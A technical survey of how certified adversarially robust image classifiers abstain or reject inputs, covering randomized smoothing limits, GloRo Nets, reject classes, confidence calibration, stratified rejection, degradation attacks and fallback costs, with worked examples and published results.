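An abstention does not show that an answer is fragile. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional base classifier that returns one class in an interval around zero and another class everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.67 to 0.67 and σ = 1, at most 49.7% of an input's noisy copies fall in the interval, wherever the input lies. The outer class therefore wins the vote everywhere, and no perturbation can change the answer. At zero, however, it wins by only 50.3% to 49.7%, and with 100,000 copies the procedure abstains there about nine times in ten.

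### The largest radius a sample can certify

The most favourable sample is one in which all n copies receive the same class. If the true vote probability were p, a unanimous sample would occur with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound p = α^(1/n), so the largest certifiable radius is

σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, α^(1/n) is 0.99993. The 0.99993 quantile of a normal distribution lies 3.81 standard deviations above the mean, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. This ceiling rises slowly with the number of copies, n.

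| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ |

The ceiling causes a sudden drop in published curves. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0, because the ceiling is 1.91. The drop doesn't show whether the classifier is robust at 2.0.

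The error rate α applies to each input separately, so a long list of certificates will probably include some false ones. Leino and colleagues consider this a drawback of smoothing in safety-critical uses. The effect on averages over a test set is small. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the measured certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true figure for the same images. The correction lowers a measured 43% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to 42.8%, with 99.9% confidence, and a measured 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0%.

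The error rate matters more when the guarantee must hold for every training point. Certifying the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at α = 0.001 could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. To keep the chance of even one false certificate below 0.1%, it is enough to set α to 0.001/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, for each image. This lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.57σ. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues report 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so the whole training set would take almost nine days.

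### Forcing an abstention

A certified radius applies to the ideal classifier, but a user receives the result of a sampled vote. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this difference by moving an input to a point just inside its certified radius where the vote is almost tied. The ideal classifier still gives the same answer there, but the prediction procedure will often abstain.

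They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear lead. By the argument behind the original formula, its vote probability stays at or above a chosen level t within a distance of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the ordinary certified radius is 0.64. If only two classes receive votes, a prediction from 1,000 copies succeeds about 99.9% of the time when t is 0.6, and the leader keeps at least that share within a distance of 0.51. A prediction from 100 copies needs a t of about 0.8 to be as reliable, which reduces the distance to 0.22. A system that certifies with 100,000 copies but answers queries with 100 therefore has a certified radius much larger than the distance within which it reliably avoids abstaining.

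### A margin that is too small

The globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues, called GloRo Nets, abstain by a deterministic rule, so the same input always gets the same result. Let y_i be the score of class i, K_i an upper bound on that score's Lipschitz constant, and j the class with the highest score. The network adds one more score,

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε],

and returns ⊥ unless y_j exceeds it. The formula assumes the worst for every rival, namely that the leading score falls as fast as it can over a distance ε while the rival's score rises as fast as it can.

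Suppose an image has scores of 3.0 for "cat", 1.8 for "dog" and 1.4 for "fox", with Lipschitz bounds of 2, 1 and 3. The network adds to each lower score a bound on how much that class could gain on "cat" within distance ε. For ε = 0.3, this gives 1.8 + (2 + 1) × 0.3 = 2.7 for "dog" and 1.4 + (2 + 3) × 0.3 = 2.9 for "fox". The ⊥ score is the larger of these, 2.9, which is below 3.0, so the network returns "cat". For ε = 0.35, the figures are 2.85 and 3.15, so it returns ⊥. "Fox" causes the rejection even though "dog" is the runner-up, because "fox" has the larger Lipschitz bound.

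So if the network returns class j, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the highest-scoring class. A tighter version of the rule replaces K_i + K_j with a bound on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. The difference can change at a rate of K_i + K_j only where one score falls at its maximum rate and the other rises at its maximum rate, which may never happen.

Leino and colleagues use ε/2 in the formula to make the whole network ε-globally robust. This works because, when two accepted inputs are at most ε apart, both of their certificates cover the midpoint between them.

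The training loss includes the reject output ⊥ as an extra class with a target probability of zero, because ⊥ is never the right answer for a training point. In the example with ε = 0.3, including the ⊥ score in the softmax lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.42 and raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.41 to 0.88. Training can reduce this loss by widening the lead of "cat" or by making the scores less steep, and both changes help certification.

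This loss is also relevant to whether a certified fit can be confident. With two classes, at a correctly classified training point, the network's worst-case confidence within distance ε, calculated without ⊥, is at least the probability it gives the true label when ⊥ is included. This bound can fail with more classes because the single ⊥ score represents only the most threatening rival class.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with separate terms for correctness and robustness. One term is the cross-entropy without ⊥, the other measures how much the probabilities change when ⊥ is added, and a weight λ balances the two. Earlier Lipschitz-margin training by Tsuzuku and colleagues instead raised the scores of all wrong classes by the same amount, which also penalises a network for classes whose boundaries are far away.

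The table shows the 2021 results on test images, for ℓ2 radii. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set | ε | Accuracy ignoring ⊥ | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

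LipNeXt has since raised the certified figure for CIFAR-10 at this radius to 81.7%, but the older result shows where rejections come from. The older network labelled 77.0% of images correctly but rejected 18.6 percentage points of them. An attack succeeded on 7.8 of those points, so these rejections were justified. For the other 10.8 points, the researchers neither found an adversarial example nor proved that none existed.

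Loose Lipschitz bounds explain part of that remainder. For this network, the computed bound was 15.8 and a search for steep places found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant lies between the two. If it were 11.0, certified accuracy would rise to about 64%.

GloRo Nets are also much faster to certify than smoothed classifiers. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours. The Lipschitz bounds have to be computed only once, after training.

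### A learned reject class

A GloRo Net's ⊥ score follows from a formula, so the network cannot learn to reject an input that has a large enough margin. Certified detection instead makes rejection an ordinary class with its own weights. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained such a network so that a proof covers the classifier and detector together.

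Let y be the true class, a the reject class and k any other class, with scores z_y, z_a and z_k. The proof must show that for every k and every perturbation within the radius,

max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0.

The true class or the reject class always scores at least as high as any wrong class, but which of the two scores higher can vary from one perturbation to another.

As Baharlouei and colleagues describe it, the training loss has three parts:

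L = L_robust + λ₁·L_abstain + λ₂·L_natural.

L_natural is the cross-entropy on clean images and L_robust is the worst-case cross-entropy on perturbed ones, with the true label as the target in both. L_abstain also considers the worst perturbation, but at each perturbed input it takes the smaller of the losses for the true label and the reject class. If a perturbed image gets a probability of 0.2 for the true class, 0.7 for rejection and 0.1 for a wrong class, its loss is 1.61 when only the true label counts and 0.36 when rejection is also acceptable. L_natural discourages the network from also rejecting clean images. Nobody can compute the worst-case terms exactly for a large network, so training minimises upper bounds based on interval bound propagation.

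Applying interval bounds to each score difference separately would lose most of the benefit of the reject class. Suppose the last hidden layer has one value h, which interval bounds place between 0 and 1, and that z_y − z_k = 1 − 2h and z_a − z_k = 2h − 0.5. The true class scores higher than k when h is below 0.5, and the reject class does when h is above 0.25, so at least one of them always scores higher than k. But neither difference is positive over the whole interval, since their lowest values are −1 and −0.5.

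A weighted average solves this problem. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so if some weighted average of the differences is non-negative over the whole interval, the required condition holds. Equal weights give

½(1 − 2h) + ½(2h − 0.5) = 0.25

for every h, which completes the proof. In a real network, the average is a linear function of many hidden values. Its minimum over the interval bounds is easy to find by setting each value to its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and to its upper bound otherwise. The verifier then searches for the weights that make this minimum as large as possible. Any weights that make it non-negative provide a valid proof, even if the search stopped early.

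On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report a provable robust error of 63.63% and a clean error of 55.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. At 16/255, the provable robust error is 67.92% and the clean error is 66.37%. Certified accuracy at 8/255 is 36.4%, slightly above the 33% that a certified classifier without a reject class had reached. Clean accuracy at 8/255 was only 44.4%, so the network was far from a useful image classifier.

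### Several reject classes

A single reject class may be unable to cover every kind of dangerous perturbation. Let h now range from −1 to 1, with clean images of the true class at 0. The true class always scores 1, and two wrong classes score 3h − 1 and −3h − 1, so they outscore the true class towards opposite ends of the interval.

A single reject score that is linear in h cannot fix this. It must be at least 2 at h = −1 and h = 1 to beat the wrong classes there, so it is also at least 2 at h = 0. That is above the true class's score of 1, so the model rejects clean images. Two reject scores, 3h − 0.5 and −3h − 0.5, solve the problem. Each is always 0.5 above the score of one of the wrong classes, and both are −0.5 at h = 0, well below the true class's score.

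Separate reject classes don't let a network represent anything new, because an extra layer could merge them into one by taking the highest reject score. But interval bounds get looser with every layer, so merging the classes can make the network harder to verify. Baharlouei and colleagues showed this on 400 points with two equivalent networks. With two reject classes, interval bounds verified 14 points through rejection and failed on 13. With the classes merged by an extra layer, they verified 8 through rejection and failed on 21.

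Baharlouei and colleagues verify a network with several reject classes by extending the weighted average to all of them. Each wrong class gets its own set of weights, so different reject classes can guard against different errors.

On CIFAR-10, small networks with one convolutional layer improved as the number of reject classes rose from one to four without other changes, then got worse. With ten reject classes, they did worse than with one, because they assigned almost all the perturbed images to a few of those classes. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. They added a penalty for any reject class whose average weight in the proofs falls below a threshold, and ten reject classes then worked about as well as four.

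Using multiple reject classes instead of one is reported to raise verified accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on MNIST. A tighter verifier based on branch and bound added another 1 to 2 points on the CIFAR-10 networks. The benefit was much smaller in a test of deeper networks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. An attack succeeded on 3.91% of images, compared with 4.15% for a single reject class, but these rates are for one attack and are not certified. Clean error rose from 4.74% to 4.97%.

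### Passing rejected inputs to another model

When a check fails, a system can pass the input to a second, more accurate model with weaker guarantees or none, instead of returning ⊥ to its user. Baharlouei et al. cite Müller et al. (2021) as an example of combining certified architectures to improve both clean and robust accuracy.

Sending the images that the GloRo Net rejects to an ordinary network would probably produce many more correct answers, although none of the extra ones would have a certificate. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with the same layout had 85.7% accuracy, while the GloRo Net was both correct and certified on 58.4% of images.

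Using a second model to answer inputs that fail the first model's check can also weaken the guarantee on inputs that pass it. Suppose the first model answers only if it certifies a radius of at least ε, and it certifies a radius R at an input x. An attacker can move x to a point within distance R where the check fails. The second model then answers and may choose a different class. The first model's certificate is still true, but it no longer applies to the answer the user receives.

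With a global Lipschitz bound, moving an input a distance d lowers its certified radius by at most d. Every input within R − ε of x therefore still passes the check and gets the same label. If ε is 0.3 and R is 0.5, the combined system guarantees its answer only within a distance of 0.2. To guarantee a radius of 0.3 with the same ε, the first model must certify 0.6.

If a larger radius isn't available, the developer also has to prove something about the second model. For example, if both models are certified to return the same label throughout the safe region, the answer cannot change, whichever model handles each input. Returning ⊥ avoids the problem because it never introduces a conflicting label.

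Leino and colleagues suggest a different fallback: running a slower, more precise verifier on inputs that the global Lipschitz bound fails to certify. The guarantee still holds because the same classifier supplies every label and only the proof changes. This can recover inputs that were rejected because the bound was loose, but not inputs that are too close to a decision boundary.

### How abstentions count in the results

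Published accuracy figures treat abstentions in different ways, as the table shows.

| Defence | Abstains on a clean input | Abstains on a perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Neither correct nor certified | Possible even within the certified radius |
| GloRo Nets | Counts against certified accuracy but not against clean accuracy | Allowed by global robustness |
| Certified detection | Counts against clean accuracy | Counts as a successful defence |

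How we count abstentions can change which version of a defence looks better. In the ImageNet results for smoothing, the version with 10,000 noisy copies labels 69% of all images correctly, and the version with 100 copies labels 65%. If we leave out the abstentions, accuracy is 69.7% with 10,000 copies and 73.9% with 100. If we count an abstention as a safe outcome, the figures are 70% and 77%. Both versions approximate the same classifier, but the one with 100 copies, which takes less computation, looks worse by the usual measure and better by the other two.

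For certified detection, the verification condition in Baharlouei and colleagues allows rejection anywhere in the safe region, including at the clean image. A network that rejects everything would therefore satisfy it on every image. This makes verified accuracy meaningful only alongside clean accuracy, and even the pair can mislead. If both were 50%, the verified images could in principle be exactly the ones the network fails to label correctly. Tramèr's definition avoids this by applying both requirements to the same image.

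Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use two scoring rules in *Robust Privacy*, which applies randomized smoothing to privacy. They reason that if every input in a neighbourhood gets the same label, the label cannot reveal which of those inputs a person submitted. The certified radius then measures how much privacy this provides.

In one experiment, researchers used 100,000 insurance records to predict who was at high risk and to measure how precisely an observer could infer each person's age. They reported abstentions separately because an input without a certificate has no radius, and leaving such inputs out would overstate the guarantee. They set α to 0.01 and took 1,000 or 5,000 noisy copies of each record. With 1,000 copies, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased abstentions from 0.09% to 8.12% and lowered accuracy from 99.84% to 81.95%. Using 5,000 copies at σ = 1.0 cut abstentions to 3.63%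 and raised accuracy to 84.21%.

The larger sample also increased the median certified radius. At σ = 0.1, it rose from 4.15 to 4.97, apparently in years of age. This 20% increase almost exactly matches the increase in the sampling ceiling, from 2.61σ to 3.11σ. The votes for a typical record were therefore probably unanimous, and the number of copies, not the classifier, limited the radius.

In another experiment, Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reconstruct recognisable faces by repeatedly querying a face classifier. The smoothed classifier always returned the majority label, without checking whether it could certify the answer, so the attack could not fail just because the classifier abstained. With σ = 0.05 and 100 noisy copies, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, while accuracy was 98.4%. Because the labels come without certificates, the result is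 evidence about this one attack and does not prove a limit on what an attacker can learn.

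## What abstention costs

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, answers only the 700 for which it can certify a radius of r, and labels 620 of those correctly. Its certified accuracy is 62%, its coverage is 70%, and its accuracy on the inputs it answers is 88.6%. Certified accuracy alone does not show that 80 of its answers are wrong, because a classifier that answered 640 inputs with only 20 errors would also reach 62%.

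Accuracy on answered inputs leaves out the 300 rejected ones. Suppose the classifier would have labelled 180 of them correctly. Rejection then prevents 120 errors but withholds 180 correct answers. If each error has a loss of 1 and each abstention a loss of c, the total loss is 200 when the classifier answers everything and 80 + 300c when it can abstain, so rejection lowers the total loss only if c is below 0.4.

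These costs arise only if the system runs its check after deployment. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this use from training on a worst-case loss and from measuring how many test inputs a finished model can certify. A deployed model with a published certified accuracy may still answer every input. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) notes that a certified accuracy measured in advance applies only if later inputs resemble the test data. Checking each input avoids that assumption, but the system then needs a way to handle the inputs that fail.

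### Rejecting on confidence or on radius

A developer can reject inputs with low confidence or inputs with a small certified radius. With two classes and one Lipschitz constant for all inputs, the two rules are equivalent, because confidence and radius both depend only on the margin.

With more than two classes, confidence and certified radius can rank inputs differently. Suppose there are ten classes and L = 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2. At one input, the leading class scores 2 more than each of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 0.45 and a radius of 1.41. At another, the leading class scores 1.5 more than the runner-up and far more than the rest, which gives a confidence of 0.82 and a radius of 1.06. A confidence threshold of 0.6 accepts only the second input, while a required radius of 1.2 accepts only the first.

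High confidence guarantees some radius only if the developer has a proven bound on L. When the leading class has a probability p above 1/2, the runner-up has at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). With L = 1, a confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore guarantees a radius of about 1.55.

A confidence threshold removes answers that are likely to be wrong, if confidence is reasonably well calibrated, while a radius threshold removes answers that a perturbation might change. A system can apply both, but it will then answer at most as many inputs as it would under the stricter threshold alone.

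### Abstaining near the boundary and learning to abstain

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) count an abstention as an error on a clean input but not on a perturbed one. Their simpler baseline method uses an adversarially trained network and rejects every input within a distance γ of its decision boundary. Computing this distance exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the method runs an attack of size γ on each input and abstains if the attack changes the label. The method provides no certificate because this check is an attack rather than a proof.

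The choice of γ affects both the clean error and the error under attack. A clean input's signed distance is its distance to the boundary if the network labels it correctly, and minus that distance if not. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose signed distance is at most t. A clean input gets a correct answer only if its signed distance exceeds γ, so the clean error, counting abstentions as errors, is F(γ). An attacker who moves an input by up to ε can lower its signed distance by at most ε. The network accepts a wrong label only if the signed distance falls below −γ, which is possible only if it started below ε − γ. The error under attack is therefore at most F(ε − γ).

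As γ rises from 0 to ε, the clean error rises from F(0) to F(ε), and the bound on the error under attack falls by the same amount, from F(ε) to F(0).

Laidlaw and Feizi's second method, CARL, adds an abstain class and trains the network to classify and abstain together. For a perturbed input, let p_y be the probability of the true label and p_a that of abstaining. The loss is either −ln(p_y + p_a) or the product of −ln p_y and −ln p_a. Both losses are low when either probability is high. A weight λ sets how much perturbed inputs count relative to clean ones. Certified detection also trains an abstain class, but it uses proven bounds. CARL uses perturbations found by an attack, so it provides no certificate either.

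The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 in the last column.

| Method | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
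| CARL, product loss, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Raising γ from 0 to 8/255 made the baseline abstain on 47.7% of clean images, more than half of which it would otherwise have labelled correctly. The change also reduced the error under attack to 11.7%, below the bound of 22.9%.

CARL adjusts the decision boundary and the rejected region together. With the product loss and λ = 1/2, it gives more correct answers than the baseline at 4/255 and makes fewer errors under attack. With the sum loss and λ = 1, it abstains as often as that baseline and gives more correct answers, but is easier to attack. Its results suggest a modest improvement in the trade-off on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it more than halved the baseline's error under attack at the same clean error.

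These error rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. Laidlaw and Feizi tried six attacks on CARL. Against the product-loss network with λ = 1/2, the most successful attack caused errors on 22.3% of images, but at least one of the six succeeded on 28.2%. They tested the baseline with only one attack, so its measured error may understate the true error by more.

### Training confidence to fall with distance

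A confidence threshold works better if perturbed inputs get low confidence, but ordinary adversarial training pushes the probability of the true label towards 1 throughout the safe region. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead uses a target that mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. For an input at ℓ∞ distance d from a training point, the true label has a weight of (1 − d/ε)^10. With ten classes, its target probability is 1 at the training point, 0.41 at a distance of ε/10, and barely above 0.10 at ε/2. The worst-case confidence is therefore low by design, and the method protects against perturbed inputs by rejecting those below the threshold.

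Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. They then attacked the network by searching for perturbations that give a wrong class high confidence. The table compares their method, CCAT, with ordinary adversarial training under the same rejection rule. Each figure is the error rate among images for which some allowed perturbation passes the threshold. In training, both methods used only the first perturbation listed for each data set.

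| Data set | Perturbation | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT's main advantage was against perturbations unlike those in training. It also reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. Without any rejection, its clean error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for an ordinary network.

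Stutz and colleagues explain the gain in clean accuracy with an example of two points that have different labels and lie a distance ε apart, so each is inside the other's safe region. Adversarial training trains the model to have high confidence in both labels at both points, so at best it classifies only the more common point correctly. CCAT gives a point's label almost no weight at distance ε, so it can classify both points correctly. The points are still not robust, because an attacker can move one exactly onto the other.

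CCAT has no certificate, and a later evaluation was less favourable. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) used stronger attacks and found an error of 16.8% on MNIST at radius 0.3, although their definition of error differs slightly. They also tested whether small perturbations could make CCAT reject an image, which the earlier measure had left out. At radius 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST images and had 75.5% accuracy under attack if rejecting a perturbed image counted as a success. But for 99.3% of the images, a perturbation of size 0.02 or less could make CCAT reject the image.

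### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting a slightly perturbed input should cost more than rejecting a heavily perturbed one, because the classifier could probably have labelled the first correctly. They call this stratified rejection. The cost of rejecting an input at distance d from the original is ℓ(d), a function that lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with d. One choice is a step function, which is 1 up to a distance α₀ε and 0 beyond it. Another is a ramp, (1 − d/ε)^t.

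The total robust loss at an input is the highest loss an attacker can cause within distance ε. It is 1 if any perturbation gets a wrong label. Otherwise it is the highest rejection loss among the perturbations that are rejected, or 0 if none are. With ε = 0.3 and a ramp with t = 1, an attacker who needs a distance of at least 0.24 to force a rejection causes a loss of 0.2. If a distance of 0.03 is enough, the loss is 0.9.

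The right cost function may be unknown during training, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve, R(α), for α from 0 to 1. R(α) is the share of inputs for which some perturbation of up to ε gets a wrong label or some perturbation of up to αε is rejected. At α = 0, a rejection counts as an error only on the clean input, as in Tramèr's definition. At α = 1, rejecting any perturbation of up to ε counts as an error. If the cost of a rejection falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows, the average total robust loss is a weighted average of R(α). For the ramp cost with t = 1, it is the plain average.

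Their main theorem concerns two classes. Take any classifier that always answers, and add a rule that rejects inputs within δε of its decision boundary. Then R(α) for the new classifier is at most the old classifier's error under perturbations of size

max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The two terms correspond to the two ways the new classifier can fail. If it rejects a perturbation of size αε or less, the original input must lie within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. If it accepts a perturbation of size ε or less but gives it the wrong label, the attacker must have crossed the boundary and gone δε beyond it, so a correctly labelled original must lie within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that no general bound can be better.

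For example, suppose the old classifier labels every input correctly and every input is at least 3ε/4 from its boundary. With δ = 1/4, the new classifier is correct for every perturbation smaller than ε/2 and never gives a wrong label within ε. The old classifier gives a wrong label somewhere within ε of every input that lies between 3ε/4 and ε from the boundary.

For a given α, the bound is lowest at δ = (1 − α)/2, where both terms equal (1 + α)ε/2. This is ε/2 if small rejections carry no penalty and ε if no rejection is allowed. At the training points, the bound agrees with the condition D > r + s for labels that must stay fixed within s and never be wrong within r. But no single δ is best for every cost function, because a wide rejected band helps when rejection is lightly penalized and can increase the total loss when it is heavily penalized.

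Chen and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called CPR, which uses essentially the same rule as Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline. It runs a short attack within a small radius and rejects the input if the label changes. Like the baseline, it provides no certificate. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set the radius to 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) so that CPR would reject about 5% of correctly labelled clean images.

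The table gives the average total robust loss for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The first and third methods use adversarially trained networks.

| Data set | Method | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
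| CIFAR-10 | Confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

CCAT does much worse once it is penalized for rejecting inputs with small changes. For CIFAR-10, the second column includes a penalty for rejecting changes of up to 0.4/255, which is less than one step in a stored pixel value, so an attacker limited to ordinary image files could not make them. For MNIST the limit is 0.015, or almost four steps, so such an attacker could make some of these changes.

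CPR has the lowest loss except on MNIST with the ramp, which also penalizes rejecting larger perturbations. CPR rejects many of these. Under attacks of size 0.3, it rejected or misclassified 87.7% of MNIST images, although its loss was only 0.039 when rejecting perturbed images was not penalized.

### Pushing a valid input into rejection

Certified classifiers have the same weakness. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that any defence that checks for robustness around the input it receives can reject an input that is not adversarial, and that an attacker can force such rejections with small changes.

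Suppose a system requires a radius of r = 0.3, and a clean input lies 0.5 from the decision boundary. No perturbation of size 0.3 can change its class. But a perturbation of 0.3 straight towards the boundary leaves a distance of only 0.2, so the system rejects the perturbed input because a further movement of 0.3 could change the class. The system doesn't have the clean input to compare against, so its check can't account for the distance the input has already moved.

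A perturbation of size r can move an input from distance R to distance R − r from the boundary. The input still has the required radius r only if R is at least 2r. Inputs with a radius between r and 2r are safe from wrong answers but not from forced abstention. With a global Lipschitz bound, a certified radius of 2r is enough to rule out both.

On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network was correct and certified on 81.7% of test images at radius 0.14, but on only 68.6% at twice that radius. If a system required a radius of 0.14, perturbations of that size could therefore force it to abstain on up to 13.1% of the test images, which it would otherwise answer correctly.

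Under this stricter requirement, two differently labelled training points must each be more than 2r from the decision boundary. Their distances to the boundary add up to at most the distance between them, so they must be more than 4r apart. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, 4r is 0.124. The closest differently labelled training images are 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, which meets the condition, but only 0.094 apart in SVHN. For at least one pair of SVHN images, therefore, no classifier can label both correctly and keep the required radius after every perturbation of size 0.031.

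A more exact verifier does not solve the problem, since even a perfect one would reject the input in the example. Training for a radius of 2r would help, but it usually lowers accuracy. Another option is to check a smaller radius s. A perturbation of size r then cannot force an abstention if R is at least r + s, and cannot produce an accepted wrong answer if R is greater than r − s. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the input at distance 0.5 is safe from both. But each answer is then guaranteed only within a radius of 0.1.

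### When the fallback becomes overloaded

The cost of a forced abstention depends on what the system does next. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into those that give a less reliable answer and those that reduce availability by refusing to act or using more resources. If the system abstains on a share a of inputs, its average usefulness is

(1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback,

where u is the average usefulness of each component's answers. Its average cost per input is

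c_model + a·c_fallback,

because the system always runs the model first. For example, suppose the model takes 0.005 seconds and a human reviewer takes 5 seconds. The average is about 0.1 seconds if the system abstains on 2% of inputs and 4.5 seconds if it abstains on 90%. A review team large enough for the first case would quickly fall behind in the second.

Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker who could make the scanner abstain repeatedly would delay legitimate updates without getting any malware accepted. The same kind of attack would disable self-driving in a car that hands control back to the driver when it cannot reliably read a sign.

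In their experiments, someone who supplies the model or contributes some of its data tampers with the training. On MNIST and a set of German traffic signs, this reduced the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points on inputs carrying a particular mark, without making any certificate false. For networks trained to be certifiable, certified robustness on inputs without the mark stayed almost the same, so testing before deployment would probably not reveal the problem. The researchers adapted existing defences against hidden behaviour introduced during training, but these had little or no effect, and they call for new defences designed to protect the certifier.

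## Varying radii and sets of labels as alternatives to rejection

If two training points with different labels are less than 2r apart, a classifier can return ⊥ for inputs between them. Developers can instead let the radius vary, so that each point's radius is limited by its distance from points with other labels. They can also let the classifier return a set of labels, such as {cat, dog}.

### One radius for unequal gaps

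Suppose a line has a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and another cat at 9. The separation D is 1, so a fixed radius must be below 0.5 at every point. The cat at 0 cannot have a larger radius, but a nearest-neighbour rule gives the cat at 9 a radius of almost 4. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses a similar example to argue that a fixed radius can reduce accuracy where classes are close and robustness where they are far apart.

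If each point has its own radius, the condition D > 2r becomes

r_u + r_v < distance between u and v

for every pair of points with different labels. Setting each radius slightly below half the distance to the nearest differently labelled point always satisfies it. In MNIST, by the distances that Dai and colleagues computed, this gives average ℓ2 radii of about 2.1 for ones and 3.5 for zeros.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri go further and use regions that need not be balls. Their region for an input x contains every input closer to x than to any possible input where x's label is not the more likely one. If the three points on the line are the only possible inputs, the dog's region runs from 0.5 to 5. It extends 0.5 towards one cat and 4 towards the other, whereas a ball around the dog could extend only 0.5 in each direction.

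The classifier that fills these regions gives each possible input its more likely label, and every other input the label of the nearest possible input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that it is as accurate as any classifier can be, even if an answer counts as correct only when the classifier gives it throughout the input's region. Another classifier with the same accuracy may have larger regions at some inputs, but not at every input.

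Their consistency result concerns methods that learn this classifier from data. It uses slightly smaller regions, where the region around x contains the inputs whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other class, for some κ below 1. If the only points are the cat at 0 and the dog at 1, and κ = 0.5, the cat's region runs from −1 to 1/3. A method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, the share of new inputs that it labels correctly throughout their regions approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

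A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the k training points closest to the input. With n training points, its ordinary accuracy approaches the best possible if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Neighbourhood consistency also requires k to grow faster than log n, because the classifier must be right at every input in a region, and if k is small, a misleading majority is likely somewhere in the region. Histogram classifiers, which divide the input space into cells and take a vote in each, can fail with any amount of data because some cells between the classes never receive a training point.

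Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested kernel classifiers, which weight each training point's vote by its distance from the input. On artificial data with 20% of labels flipped, a classifier whose weights fell exponentially with distance approached the maximum of 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A classifier whose weights fell more slowly was accurate, but its robustness got worse as κ grew.

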